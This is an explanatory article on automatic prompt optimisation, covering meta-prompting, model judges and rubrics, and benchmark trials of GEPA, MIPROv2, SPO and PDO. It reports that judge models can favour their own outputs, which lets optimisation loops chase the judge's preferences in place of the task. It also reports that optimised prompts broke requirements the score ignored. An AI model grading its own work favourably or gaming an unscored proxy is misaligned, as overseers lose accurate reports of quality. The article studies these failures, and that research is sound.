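# Meta-prompting and model-graded evaluation of prompts: explicit criteria and self-preference

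## How one model writes, runs and grades another model's prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a prompt is the text that sets its task. Companies write prompts for repeated jobs, such as sorting emails or summarising reports, and run the same prompt on thousands of inputs. Small changes in wording can change the results substantially, so finding a prompt that works takes much trial and error. Developers now give much of that work to language models, a process usually called automatic prompt optimisation. One model proposes a better prompt, a model runs it, often a model grades the output, and the cycle repeats.

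Whether the cycle improves anything depends partly on whether someone has written down what a good output is. Otherwise, the grading model has to use its own standard. The result also depends on whether the grader is fair, because a model may favour text it produced itself.

### Two meanings of "meta-prompting"

The literature uses "meta-prompting" for two different techniques, sometimes under nearly identical titles. In *Meta-Prompting*, Suzgun and Kalai (2024) use the term for a way of answering a single hard question. One model acts as a conductor. It receives the question and fixed instructions, and at each turn it either gives a final answer or writes instructions for an "expert", such as a mathematician or an essayist. The expert is the same model, started fresh with only the text the conductor passes on. A program adds the expert's reply to the conductor's history, and the exchange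 continues until the conductor gives a final answer or reaches the limit on rounds. The conductor writes the experts' prompts for that one question, and the procedure doesn't test whether they can be reused.

OpenAI's developer guide *Meta Prompting* defines meta-prompting as using a model to generate or improve prompts, typically a more capable model working on prompts for a weaker one. The resulting prompt will be run on new inputs, so it has to work beyond the cases at hand. Prompt optimisation uses the term in this sense, and from here on a *meta-prompt* is a prompt that asks a model to write, criticise or revise another prompt. The idea goes back at least to *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which proposed "metaprompts" as general text that a model expands into a specific prompt, such as the opening words "This problem asks us to". *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*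 (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2023) uses the term in a rarer sense, for a structured template that contains no worked examples.

### One pass through the loop

For example, a retailer might receive several hundred complaints a day and want a short summary at the top of each for its support staff. Its first prompt is "Summarise this complaint." One customer complains that her new kettle leaked the second time she used it. She has emailed support twice without a reply, and she wants her money back.

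The loop starts by running the prompt as it stands. The *target model*, which will do the job in daily use, summarises a batch of perhaps fifty complaints. For the kettle complaint, it returns "A customer is unhappy about a faulty kettle and poor service."

The fifty summaries then have to be graded. Where each input has a known correct answer, a *reference answer*, ordinary code can compare the output with it. Summaries have many acceptable forms, so the retailer uses a *judge*, a model that grades or compares outputs. Silva, Mendes and Oliveira (2026) say in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that model judges have spread because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, and because older automatic measures often match human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks.

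The failures go to the *optimiser*, the model that proposes new versions of the prompt. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023) gives its optimiser a meta-prompt containing the current prompt, a batch of cases the target model got wrong, and the correct answers. The meta-prompt also contains questions about whether the prompt describes the task correctly, whether it needs editing and, if so, what should change. The optimiser writes a critique and then a revised prompt. For the retailer, the critique might be that many summaries omit what the customer is asking for, and the revision might read "Summarise this complaint and state what the customer wants."

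Where no correct answers exist, the critique can use written feedback. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop for a prompt that summarises pharmaceutical documents. The code turns each failed check into a sentence, for instance that the summary left out some chemical names. It adds these sentences to the meta-prompt along with the old prompt, the source text and the failed summary. It also keeps a numbered history of prompts so a developer can go back to an earlier one.

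Ye and colleagues point out that even trivial changes of wording affect a model's output, so a revision can easily do worse than the prompt it replaces. Their search therefore keeps every earlier prompt as a candidate and can return to one if the revisions are worse. In each round, it picks the *n* best prompts so far, draws *m* different batches of errors for each, and generates one revision per batch. They set both *n* and *m* to four, which gives sixteen new prompts a round.

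The candidate prompts should compete on complaints that the optimiser has not seen. Otherwise a prompt could win by including notes on the cases it will be tested on ("if the complaint is about a kettle, mention the leak"). A *held-out set* is a collection of test cases kept away from the optimiser and used only to check its work. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used two. They split their examples in half, drew failures for the optimiser from one half and used the other to choose among its proposals. They also kept a further 200 cases per task untouched until the final prompt was ready. This last set matters because, when many candidates compete, part of the winner's lead comes from luck on the cases used to select it.

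Ye and colleagues write the goal of the whole exercise as

*p\** = argmax*ₚ* Σ *f*( *M*(*x*; *p*), *y* )

The goal is to find the prompt *p* with the highest total score when the target model *M* runs it on every input *x*. The function *f* scores each output against the reference answer *y*. For an arithmetic sum, *f* is one if the answer matches and zero if it does not. The complaint summaries have no *y*, so *f* is the score the judge returns. In that case, the loop maximizes a *proxy score*, a measured number that stands in for the quality the retailer cares about.

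The same model can serve as optimiser, target model and judge, or different models can fill these roles. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) separates prompt generation from prompt execution and allows the same model or different ones for each. Krazius and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to run the prompts and to revise them. The example in OpenAI's guide uses three OpenAI models, with o1-preview rewriting the prompt, GPT-4o mini writing the summaries and GPT-4o grading them. A team that already pays for access to one good model will often use it for all three roles, so the calls differ only in the text they receive.

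### Why the outputs get the grade

A prompt's score normally comes from the outputs it produces, although asking the judge to rate the prompt's text would be quicker. The optimiser does examine the wording when it writes its critique. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, base their method on the observation that a prompt's quality shows in what the model produces with it. A long, orderly prompt can still yield summaries that leave out the refund. A prompt's quality also depends on the model that runs it, so Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat the choice of model and its settings as part of the "prompt program".

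Two or three outputs are also too few to judge a prompt by. Zheng and colleagues contrast prompts with ordinary code, which tends to be either right on everything or wrong on everything, so a few passed tests are strong evidence that it works. Many prompts work on most inputs but not all. A prompt that succeeds on 80% of complaints will pass three tests in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so three passes do little to distinguish it from a prompt that never fails.

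Some researchers have tried to avoid the test runs. Motger (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, used measurable features of a prompt's wording to predict how well it would do on software-requirements tasks, with partial success. Such predictions could shorten a long list of candidates with little compute, but the remaining prompts would still need to be run.

### From "a good summary" to four checks

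A *success criterion* is a stated condition that an output must meet to count as good. Suppose the retailer tells its judge only to decide whether each output is "a good summary". A judge could reasonably pass the kettle sentence because it is short, fluent and more or less accurate, but a support clerk would find it nearly useless because it omits the refund. A different judge might fail it for being thin, and the optimiser would then revise the prompt to require more detail, perhaps repeatedly, until the summaries are as long as the complaints. The instruction allows either verdict. Anthropic's developer documentation gives "good performance" as an example of a criterion that is too vague, and recommends specific, measurable ones.

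So the retailer asks the clerks what they need and writes this down instead:

1. The summary names the product or service.
2. It states what the customer wants, or states that the customer asked for nothing in particular.
3. It contains no fact that is absent from the complaint.
4. It is at most 40 words long.

A list like this is a *rubric*. The kettle sentence now fails on the second point, which shows the optimiser what to repair. Ordinary code can count the words. Anthropic advises using code wherever it suffices, because it is the fastest and most reliable grader, and testing a model judge for reliability before relying on it at scale. Kwatra and colleagues combine code checks for chemical names and length, a computed measure of similarity between source and summary, and a model judge for whatever the first two miss.

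The rubric still requires judgment. A person or a model has to decide whether "poor service" fairly describes two unanswered emails or is a claim the customer never made. The rubric is also incomplete, because a summary can meet all four conditions without mentioning the unanswered emails, which a clerk would want to know about before writing back. The loop doesn't favor summaries that mention them, since doing so doesn't affect the score.

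### Three formats for a judge

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways of asking a judge to evaluate outputs. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. Xiang and colleagues use such comparisons in their loop, which starts with three sample questions and the current best prompt's answers to them. The optimiser writes a new prompt, the target model uses it to answer the same questions, and the judge compares the two sets of answers. If the judge prefers the new answers, the new prompt replaces the current best. The method needs no reference answers, which makes it attractive for open-ended work. But a comparison yields only a ranking, and the better of two summaries may still be bad. The order of the outputs can also affect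 the verdict, so Xiang and colleagues repeat the comparison four times in random order, which they say reduces such biases but doesn't remove them.

In *direct scoring*, the judge gives a number. The judge in OpenAI's guide receives a news article and one summary of it, and scores the summary from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. A program can average the scores, plot them, or stop the loop once they pass a threshold. Unless the instructions define the difference between a 3 and a 4, the judge decides it. The choice of criteria can also determine in advance which prompt scores higher, as the guide's example shows. Its meta-prompt told the optimiser to ask for the type of news, tags and a sentiment analysis, and four of the judge's five criteria reward exactly those elements. The starting prompt, "Summarize this news article", had requested none of them.

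With a *yes/no rubric*, the judge answers a list of questions about a single output. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the source material, one output and the checks, and the judge answers each check Yes or No. A separate rule turns the answers into a verdict. The paper's standard rule passes an output only if every answer is Yes; a looser one allows a single No. Suppose the judge wrongly answers No 5% of the time on each of the retailer's four checks, independently. The strict rule would then fail 19% of sound summaries (1 − 0.95⁴). The looser rule would pass nearly all of these, but it would also pass the kettle sentence, whose only fault is that it omits the refund.

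In all three formats, the judge itself needs checking. *Human agreement* is how closely its verdicts match those of human raters. *Inter-judge agreement* is how closely the verdicts of several model judges match each other. Inter-judge agreement is easier to measure but is weaker evidence, because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

### When the judge is also the author

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The term doesn't cover a judge that overrates all outputs equally, which is leniency, or one that rates its own outputs higher because they are better. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of closely related models, such as a larger or smaller model from the same series.

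Pombal and colleagues use a ratio to distinguish bias from leniency. Among outputs that fail a check, they divide the rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. If the retailer's judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 15% of other models' failures, the ratio is 2. If it passes 30% of both, the ratio is 1, and the judge is lax but shows no self-preference. The calculation requires an independent way of knowing which outputs failed, which people who use a model judge usually don't have.

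Self-preference distorts a single result in a one-off evaluation, but in a loop it also affects whether the prompt is revised. Suppose the retailer uses one model to write, run and grade its prompts, and the model passes one of its own summaries that omits the refund. The optimiser then receives no report of the failure and leaves the prompt unchanged. Pombal and colleagues describe the danger as a feedback loop in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences rather than at the task.

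How much harm self-preference does depends on the grading format. When a judge compares two summaries that the same target model wrote under different prompts, either both are its own work or neither is, so a bonus based only on authorship cancels out. A subtler bias can remain if one prompt pulls the summaries closer to the judge's usual style. With direct scores or a pass mark, the bonus doesn't cancel out, and inflated scores may make the loop stop too early. The risk is clearest when the retailer asks the judge which of two companies' models should write the summaries, and the judge is one of the two.

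## Benchmark trials of methods that improve prompts

Researchers usually test prompt-improving methods on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. On most benchmarks, a program compares the target model's answer with a reference answer, leaving little room to dispute whether a new prompt beats the old one. The methods differ in how they search for a better prompt and in what they count as success. The second difference matters more for open-ended tasks like the retailer's summaries.

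### From ranked candidates to written critiques

The simplest approach is to have a model write many prompts and keep the one that scores best. Zhou and colleagues built the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) on this idea in 2022. A model reads example inputs with their correct outputs and proposes instructions for the task. A program then tests each instruction on labelled examples and ranks the instructions by score. APE can also refine its best candidates over several rounds, but Chen (2026) points out in *Simplicity Goes Far* that this search stopped helping after a few rounds and is off by default.

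In that basic version, the model proposing instructions doesn't receive the scores of its earlier ones. OPRO, a method by Yang and colleagues, has the model propose new instructions from a meta-prompt that contains a description of the task and the earlier instructions with their scores.

A score shows that a prompt did badly but not why. In 2023 Pryzant and colleagues had a model critique the errors a prompt produced and then revise the prompt to address the critique. They called the critique a "textual gradient", by analogy with the gradient in machine learning, a set of numbers that show how to change a model's parameters to reduce its error. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the idea to systems with several parts, passing criticism of the final output back to each part that contributed to it. Neither method uses calculus, and later experiments test how far the analogy holds.

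MIPROv2, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, searches over instructions and worked examples together. It scores some combinations on small batches of cases, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to choose the next combinations to try.

All these methods need labelled data. APE, OPRO and MIPROv2 usually count a prompt as better if more of its outputs match the reference answers. When Xiang and colleagues ran TextGrad for comparison, a model with access to the correct answers checked the outputs.

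### How GEPA revises a prompt

Most recent studies compare their methods with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which combines written critiques with a broader search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that may contain several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers from the documents found. The developer supplies simple starting prompts, labelled examples and a scoring function. The function returns a number and any text that explains it, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed rubric items. GEPA divides the examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses to compare prompts.

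Each round has four steps:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from its pool, which at first holds only the starting version.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set and records the execution trace, meaning everything the system wrote on the way to its answer, including reasoning and calls to tools.
3. A model reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the explanatory text. It works out which parts of the prompt led to success or failure and writes a new version. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflective mutation.
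4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the selection set. In a system with several prompts, it revises one per round, in turn. An optional step called Merge combines candidates from separate lines of descent by taking the better version of each prompt.

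In step 1, GEPA looks for candidates that do best on at least one case in the selection set, because a search that always revises the candidate with the highest average can get stuck refining one idea. Suppose the retailer has three prompts and four test complaints. Prompt A succeeds on complaints 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on 3 and 4, and prompt C on 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every complaint and better on one. The remaining prompts form a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats in this way. A is among the best on three complaints and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average than A, but it succeeds on complaint 4, which A fails, and a later revision might combine their strengths.

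The resulting prompts can be long. For a system that answers questions from several documents, one starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version explains that the first search often finds only one of the things the question mentions, and that the new query should target what is missing. It includes an example: if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

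### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. They measured effort in *rollouts*, each a single run of the system on one input, including the scoring. The test scores with Qwen3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, were as follows.

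| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without exposing private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
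| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, while GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts and averaged 3,936. Nearly two-thirds of GEPA's total gain over the starting prompts came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where a prompt can explain how to search for missing documents. GEPA's gain on IFBench was under two points, and GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME-2025.

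GEPA also outscored other prompt optimisers with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. It averaged 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad, 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 53.0 for the starting prompts. Agrawal and colleagues separately tested GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. Choosing from the Pareto front gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for revising only the current best prompt.

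### Simpler searches and better starting prompts

GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 doesn't show that every part of GEPA is necessary, because both methods also generate prompts and keep those that score well, as APE did. Chen tested how much that step achieves alone. The test version gives a model a few random solved examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt on validation cases and keeps the best one so far, without using traces or critiques.

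On GEPA's six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, this plain search matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61%. It used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, compared with GEPA's 3,936, and cost $7.70, compared with $11.34. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the plain search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The plain search first did poorly on HoVer with a small budget, and the reported result comes from a longer run with about as many rollouts as GEPA's. The averages come from a single run, so a gap of a point or two in either direction would not be surprising.

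Chen found a similar pattern in StablePrompt, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing the training changed accuracy on text classification by no more than half a point and cut the cost to about a third. With training, scores were 2.3 points higher on a set of text-generation tasks and 1.8 points higher on exam questions from many subjects.

In the trial by Krazius and colleagues, revising the prompts did not raise the average score. Prompts revised by their optimiser averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% across six datasets, compared with 74.5% for the plain starting prompts. Adding five similar solved examples to the prompt for each question raised the average to as much as 78.3%. The trial tested a weak version of the method, because the optimiser had only three rounds and GPT-4o mini had to diagnose its own mistakes.

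The starting prompt can matter more than the optimiser. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, introduced a method that runs the current prompt on the whole training set, groups the errors into recurring types, and gives the optimiser a report on them along with all earlier reports. With GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 as the target model, their method scored 70.5 on LiveBench-Math and GEPA scored 46.2. But their starting prompt scored 58.1, about 12 points more than GEPA's final prompt, while GEPA's starting prompt scored 40.6. In the same tests, MIPROv2 had a higher average than GEPA when GPT-5 wrote the revisions, but a lower one when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

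### Why some tasks respond and others don't

An optimiser can only choose well if the better prompt usually gets the better score. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when this happens. Suppose *N* prompts each produce *M* answers to the same question, and prompt *n* has a true success rate of *pₙ*, with an average of *p̄* across the prompts. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

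(*N* − 1)/*N*² · Σ *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)/*M* + (1/*N*) · Σ (*pₙ* − *p̄*)²

The first term is noise, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The second reflects the real difference between the prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 50% and 60% and eight answers each, the first term is about 0.015 and the second is 0.0025, so the noise is six times as large. With 128 answers each, the noise falls to about 0.001, and the better prompt becomes easier to identify.

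Gao and colleagues found large real differences between prompts on IFBench, where a good instruction tends to help with many questions. On competition mathematics, the differences were small compared with the noise. Adding more questions made them even harder to detect, because a prompt that helped on one question often hurt on another and the effects cancelled out. GEPA's results fit this explanation. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA raised IFBench accuracy from 35.0% to 39.1% but left AIME 2025 accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.9% against 47.0%.

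Their remedy was to train on only the few questions that best separate good prompts from bad ones. Using reinforcement learning on just two questions from AIME 2024, they obtained a prompt that scored 54.0% on AIME 2025. The result depended heavily on which questions they used. Another pair produced a prompt that scored 50.1%, and a single question produced one that scored 45.0%, below the starting point. On IFBench, training on four questions led to a lower score than training on all 64 (35.7% versus 39.5%).

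### Comparing outputs without reference answers

The retailer needs a method that works without correct answers for its summaries. One such method is Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), the comparison loop by Xiang and colleagues described earlier. Its judge's instructions state what the task requires, so the judge doesn't have to invent the whole standard itself.

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five benchmarks that have correct answers, but used the answers only for the final test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the revisions, and GPT-4o mini ran the prompts and judged the results. SPO's prompts averaged 66.9, compared with 66.6 for OPRO, which also used the answers during optimisation, and 65.0 for the best hand-written prompting technique. The margin over OPRO is too small to matter, but SPO cost $0.15 per dataset, while the methods that used labelled data cost between $2.71 and $13.14.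 On these tasks, a judge's comparisons could replace labelled data with little or no loss of accuracy.

Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO) was also tested on writing, role-play and humanities questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. GPT-4o compared the outputs and usually preferred those from the optimised prompts. This is weaker evidence, because one model's preferences guided the search and another's measured its success. Both models came from the same company and may share biases.

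SPO discards the loser after each comparison, so one bad verdict can eliminate the better prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDO, which keeps a pool of prompts and a record of every result. Comparing every pair is difficult, since twenty prompts make 190 pairs and each pair needs several comparisons to allow for the judge's mistakes.

### How PDO chooses the next duel

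Wu and colleagues treat this as a *dueling bandit* problem. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler with a limited number of coins must learn which slot machine pays best by playing them. In the dueling version, each play compares two options and reveals only the winner. PDO looks for the Copeland winner, which is the prompt that beats the most other prompts, where beating a prompt means winning more than half of the contests against it.

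For each pair of prompts, PDO records the number of duels *N* and the number of wins *W* for one of them. From these it calculates an optimistic estimate of that prompt's win rate,

*u* = *W*/*N* + √(*α* log *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the round number and *α* is a setting that controls the amount of optimism. The second part is large for pairs that have rarely met and shrinks as they meet more often. PDO counts how many opponents each prompt could plausibly beat, meaning those against which *u* is at least one half. Only the prompts with the highest count stay in contention.

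To choose among them, PDO draws a random win rate for each pair of prompts from the range that their record makes plausible (a Beta distribution with parameters *W* + 1 and *N* − *W* + 1). If a prompt has won 6 of 8 duels against an opponent, nine draws in ten fall between 0.45 and 0.9. After 60 wins in 80 duels, the range narrows to roughly 0.66 to 0.82. The prompt that beats the most opponents in these draws enters the duel. A prompt with a short record can therefore be chosen because of a high draw, which keeps the search from settling on one prompt too early.

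The opponent must be a prompt that the first one has not clearly beaten. To check this, PDO computes a pessimistic estimate by subtracting the square-root term instead of adding it. It keeps the opponents for which this estimate is at most one half, makes fresh draws, and picks the one with the highest drawn chance of winning. The judge then compares the two prompts' outputs on a batch of inputs, and PDO updates the record. The main experiments had 30 rounds. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaced the ten weakest prompts with ten new variants of the three strongest.

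*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) arranges prompts in a tree, where each new prompt revises its parent. A judge compares the outputs of parent and child in both orders, on a scale from 1 (the second output is much better) to 5 (the first is much better). If the judge answers 4 both times, it has favoured whichever output came first, and the average counts as a tie. Because these comparisons give little information about how a prompt ranks against others elsewhere in the tree, the best candidates are compared in a final tournament.

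### PDO's results and its test for circularity

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B to write the prompts and judge the duels. Among methods that used no labels, PDO had the highest average accuracy over ten runs on 13 of the tasks. On "Web of Lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth, it scored 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the best competing method. On a geometry task, it scored 59.8%, below SPO's 65.0%.

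The geometry result shows how much the method depends on its judge. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, Llama picked the right one only 59% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 85% on Web of Lies. PDO had generated better geometry prompts than the one it selected. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose from the same pool, accuracy rose to 71.2%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, which picked the right geometry answer 87% of the time, PDO overtook SPO on that task.

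The more open-ended test used MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with human-written answers. During the search for a better prompt, a judge compared outputs without seeing those answers. At the end, a judge that did see them scored the winning prompt's outputs from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 was the judge both times, so prompts might have received higher final scores for suiting Llama.

To test for this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO and had judges from other model families score the same saved outputs, on one category of question. PDO led by 0.18 points with Llama as the judge, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its lead therefore isn't due only to using Llama as the final scorer, although the size of the lead depends on the judge. The test didn't change the judge that guided the search,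 and it can't detect a bias that all five models share. A small human check partly addresses the possibility of shared bias. Ten volunteers compared outputs, without knowing their source, on 20 examples where Llama had scored the two methods differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama about which output was better.

### Moving a prompt to another model or task

A prompt is more useful if it still works when the model changes, since companies replace their models often. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 mini directly. Half of that improvement came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by nearly 28 points. The transferred prompts gained two points or less on IFBench and LiveBench-Math. Advice on how to search for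 documents seems to carry over between models better than advice on mathematics.

Gao and colleagues also found that a prompt could transfer in mathematics. Their prompt from two AIME 2024 questions improved results on later AIME exams and another competition, and it also helped a larger Qwen3 model. Its instruction was to think aloud without hiding dead ends or doubts. GEPA's prompt for the same task included geometry about line segments of fixed length, which is of little use on other problems. Neither study transferred a prompt to a frontier model, so neither shows whether such advice still helps a model that already reasons well.

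Transfer between different kinds of task is less reliable. To look for an explanation, Gong and Wen (2026) examined individual prompt edits in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected logs from optimisers run on 11 benchmarks with five models, and compared each prompt with the next version. Their main analysis covers 2,095 such pairs from MIPROv2. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy and classified the edit using GPT-4o ratings and simple text matching.

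The study is observational because the optimisers chose the edits, rather than researchers assigning them at random. An optimiser may add a warning mostly when a prompt is already failing, which could make warnings look harmful. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the earlier prompt's length, accuracy and other recorded facts, and gave more weight to cases where the optimiser's choice was unlikely. This makes prompts with and without an edit more comparable, but only on those recorded facts.

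Four associations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding general directives such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10-point drop in accuracy on mathematics, and demands to be brief or simple with an 8-point drop on logic tasks. On tasks that require following a sequence, redundant material was associated with a 6-point drop, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning with a 6-point gain. The same edit can thus help on one type of task and have no effect or do harm on another, which would explain why a prompt tuned for one benchmark performs worse than expected on another.

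These figures are suggestive at best. The mathematics result comes largely from one dataset, MultiArith, where the drop was 28 points, compared with 2 points on the other. Optimisers often change several things at once, so an effect attributed to the directive may come from another edit made at the same time. The measures also conflict in places. The paper uses word count as a rough check on redundant material, but on sequence tasks longer prompts went with higher accuracy. The study measures the effect of each revision on its own benchmark, so it offers a possible reason for failed transfer but doesn't test transfer directly.

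### What a higher score can hide

Prompts usually include requirements that the benchmark doesn't score. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions from HotpotQA with a prompt that required it to reply with a single JSON object and nothing else, cite its sources, keep the answer short, and say when the text didn't contain the answer. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt, using a score that counted only correct answers. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance.

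With GEPA, correct answers rose from 19% to 54%, but the share of outputs with missing or invalid citations also rose, by 22 percentage points. A follow-up analysis traced the citation problem to the experiment's limit of 200 tokens (word fragments) per output. GEPA's prompts led the model to reason in writing before giving the JSON object, so more than a quarter of its outputs were cut off before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, correct answers rose to 62% and citations were slightly better than under the original prompt.

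Raising the limit from 200 to 1,024 tokens also moved MIPROv2 from the fewest correct answers of the three to the most. Even at the higher limit, 39% of the outputs under GEPA's prompts had reasoning before the JSON object, although the prompts still forbade it. The benchmark's scoring program ignored the extra text, but a company's software might reject every such reply.

Han and Kim then gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. With GEPA, the share of outputs containing only valid JSON rose from 19% to 74% at the shorter limit, while correct answers fell from 54% to 47%. MIPROv2 made no progress because outputs from the starting prompt broke the format rule so often that nearly all of them scored zero. Including a requirement in the score can therefore protect it, but an all-or-nothing rule may give the optimiser too little information to improve the prompt.

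A benchmark gain is good evidence that the search works when the score is right, but much weaker evidence that it works on an open-ended task scored by a judge's opinion. If the retailer ran PDO on its complaint summaries, it would get a prompt whose summaries the judge usually prefers. The geometry task shows that a judge can miss a much better prompt already in the pool, which was discovered only by scoring the prompts against correct answers. The retailer has no such answers, so it would have to ask the clerks to rate a sample of the summaries.

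## Experiments that withhold or corrupt the success signal

A loop can find a prompt that scores higher on a benchmark without the optimiser learning anything from the correct answers, because a model asked to revise a prompt may add "think step by step" whatever the answers are. Researchers can test whether the optimiser uses the answers by running the same loop with them missing or wrong. If it relies on them, its prompts should get worse.

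Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran this test on the textual-gradient methods described earlier. They also wanted to know whether written feedback behaves like a gradient.

### Five kinds of feedback

A textual-gradient method uses three requests for each revision of a prompt. A model writes advice on how the outputs should change, turns that into advice on how the prompt should change, and then rewrites the prompt. The sequence imitates the chain rule of calculus, which is used to trace an error back to the parameters that caused it. For comparison, Melcer and colleagues also used a one-step version, in which the model reads the same cases and writes the new prompt directly.

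Every step used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the starting prompt was a plain instruction to answer the question. The first task was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level, multiple-choice science questions. The other two came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In its version of Web of Lies, the model must decide whether each of three people tells the truth, lies, or can't be classified. In Multistep Arithmetic, the model must do a calculation with newly defined operators.

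The experiment had five main conditions:

- **Correct labels.** The optimiser saw each question, the output and the right answer.
- **Wrong labels.** A false answer replaced the right one. In GPQA it was the next option on the list, in Web of Lies a random answer, and in arithmetic the right number shifted by up to 10.
- **No labels.** The optimiser saw only the question and the output.
- **Rephrase.** The optimiser saw no cases and had to reword the prompt without changing its meaning.
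- **Improve.** The optimiser saw no cases and had to rewrite the prompt for better quality and accuracy.

Each trial had ten rounds. In unvalidated trials, each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. In validated trials, the optimiser wrote three prompts per round, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on a separate set of 50 questions. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials of each unvalidated setting but only five of each validated one, because validation uses many more tokens.

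| Comparison | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels against correct labels | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| No labels against correct labels | No significant loss | Loss in unvalidated trials | No significant loss |
| "Rephrase" against the starting prompt | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |
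| "Improve" against the starting prompt | Gain | No significant gain | Gain |

None of the twelve comparisons between wrong and correct labels was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.20). Simply asking the optimiser to improve the prompt worked on two tasks but seems to have lowered accuracy in unvalidated trials on Web of Lies, where a one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.9995. Feedback with correct labels did better than this bare request on Multistep Arithmetic and in unvalidated trials on Web of Lies. Seeing cases therefore helped the optimiser, but whether the attached answers were right hardly seemed to matter.

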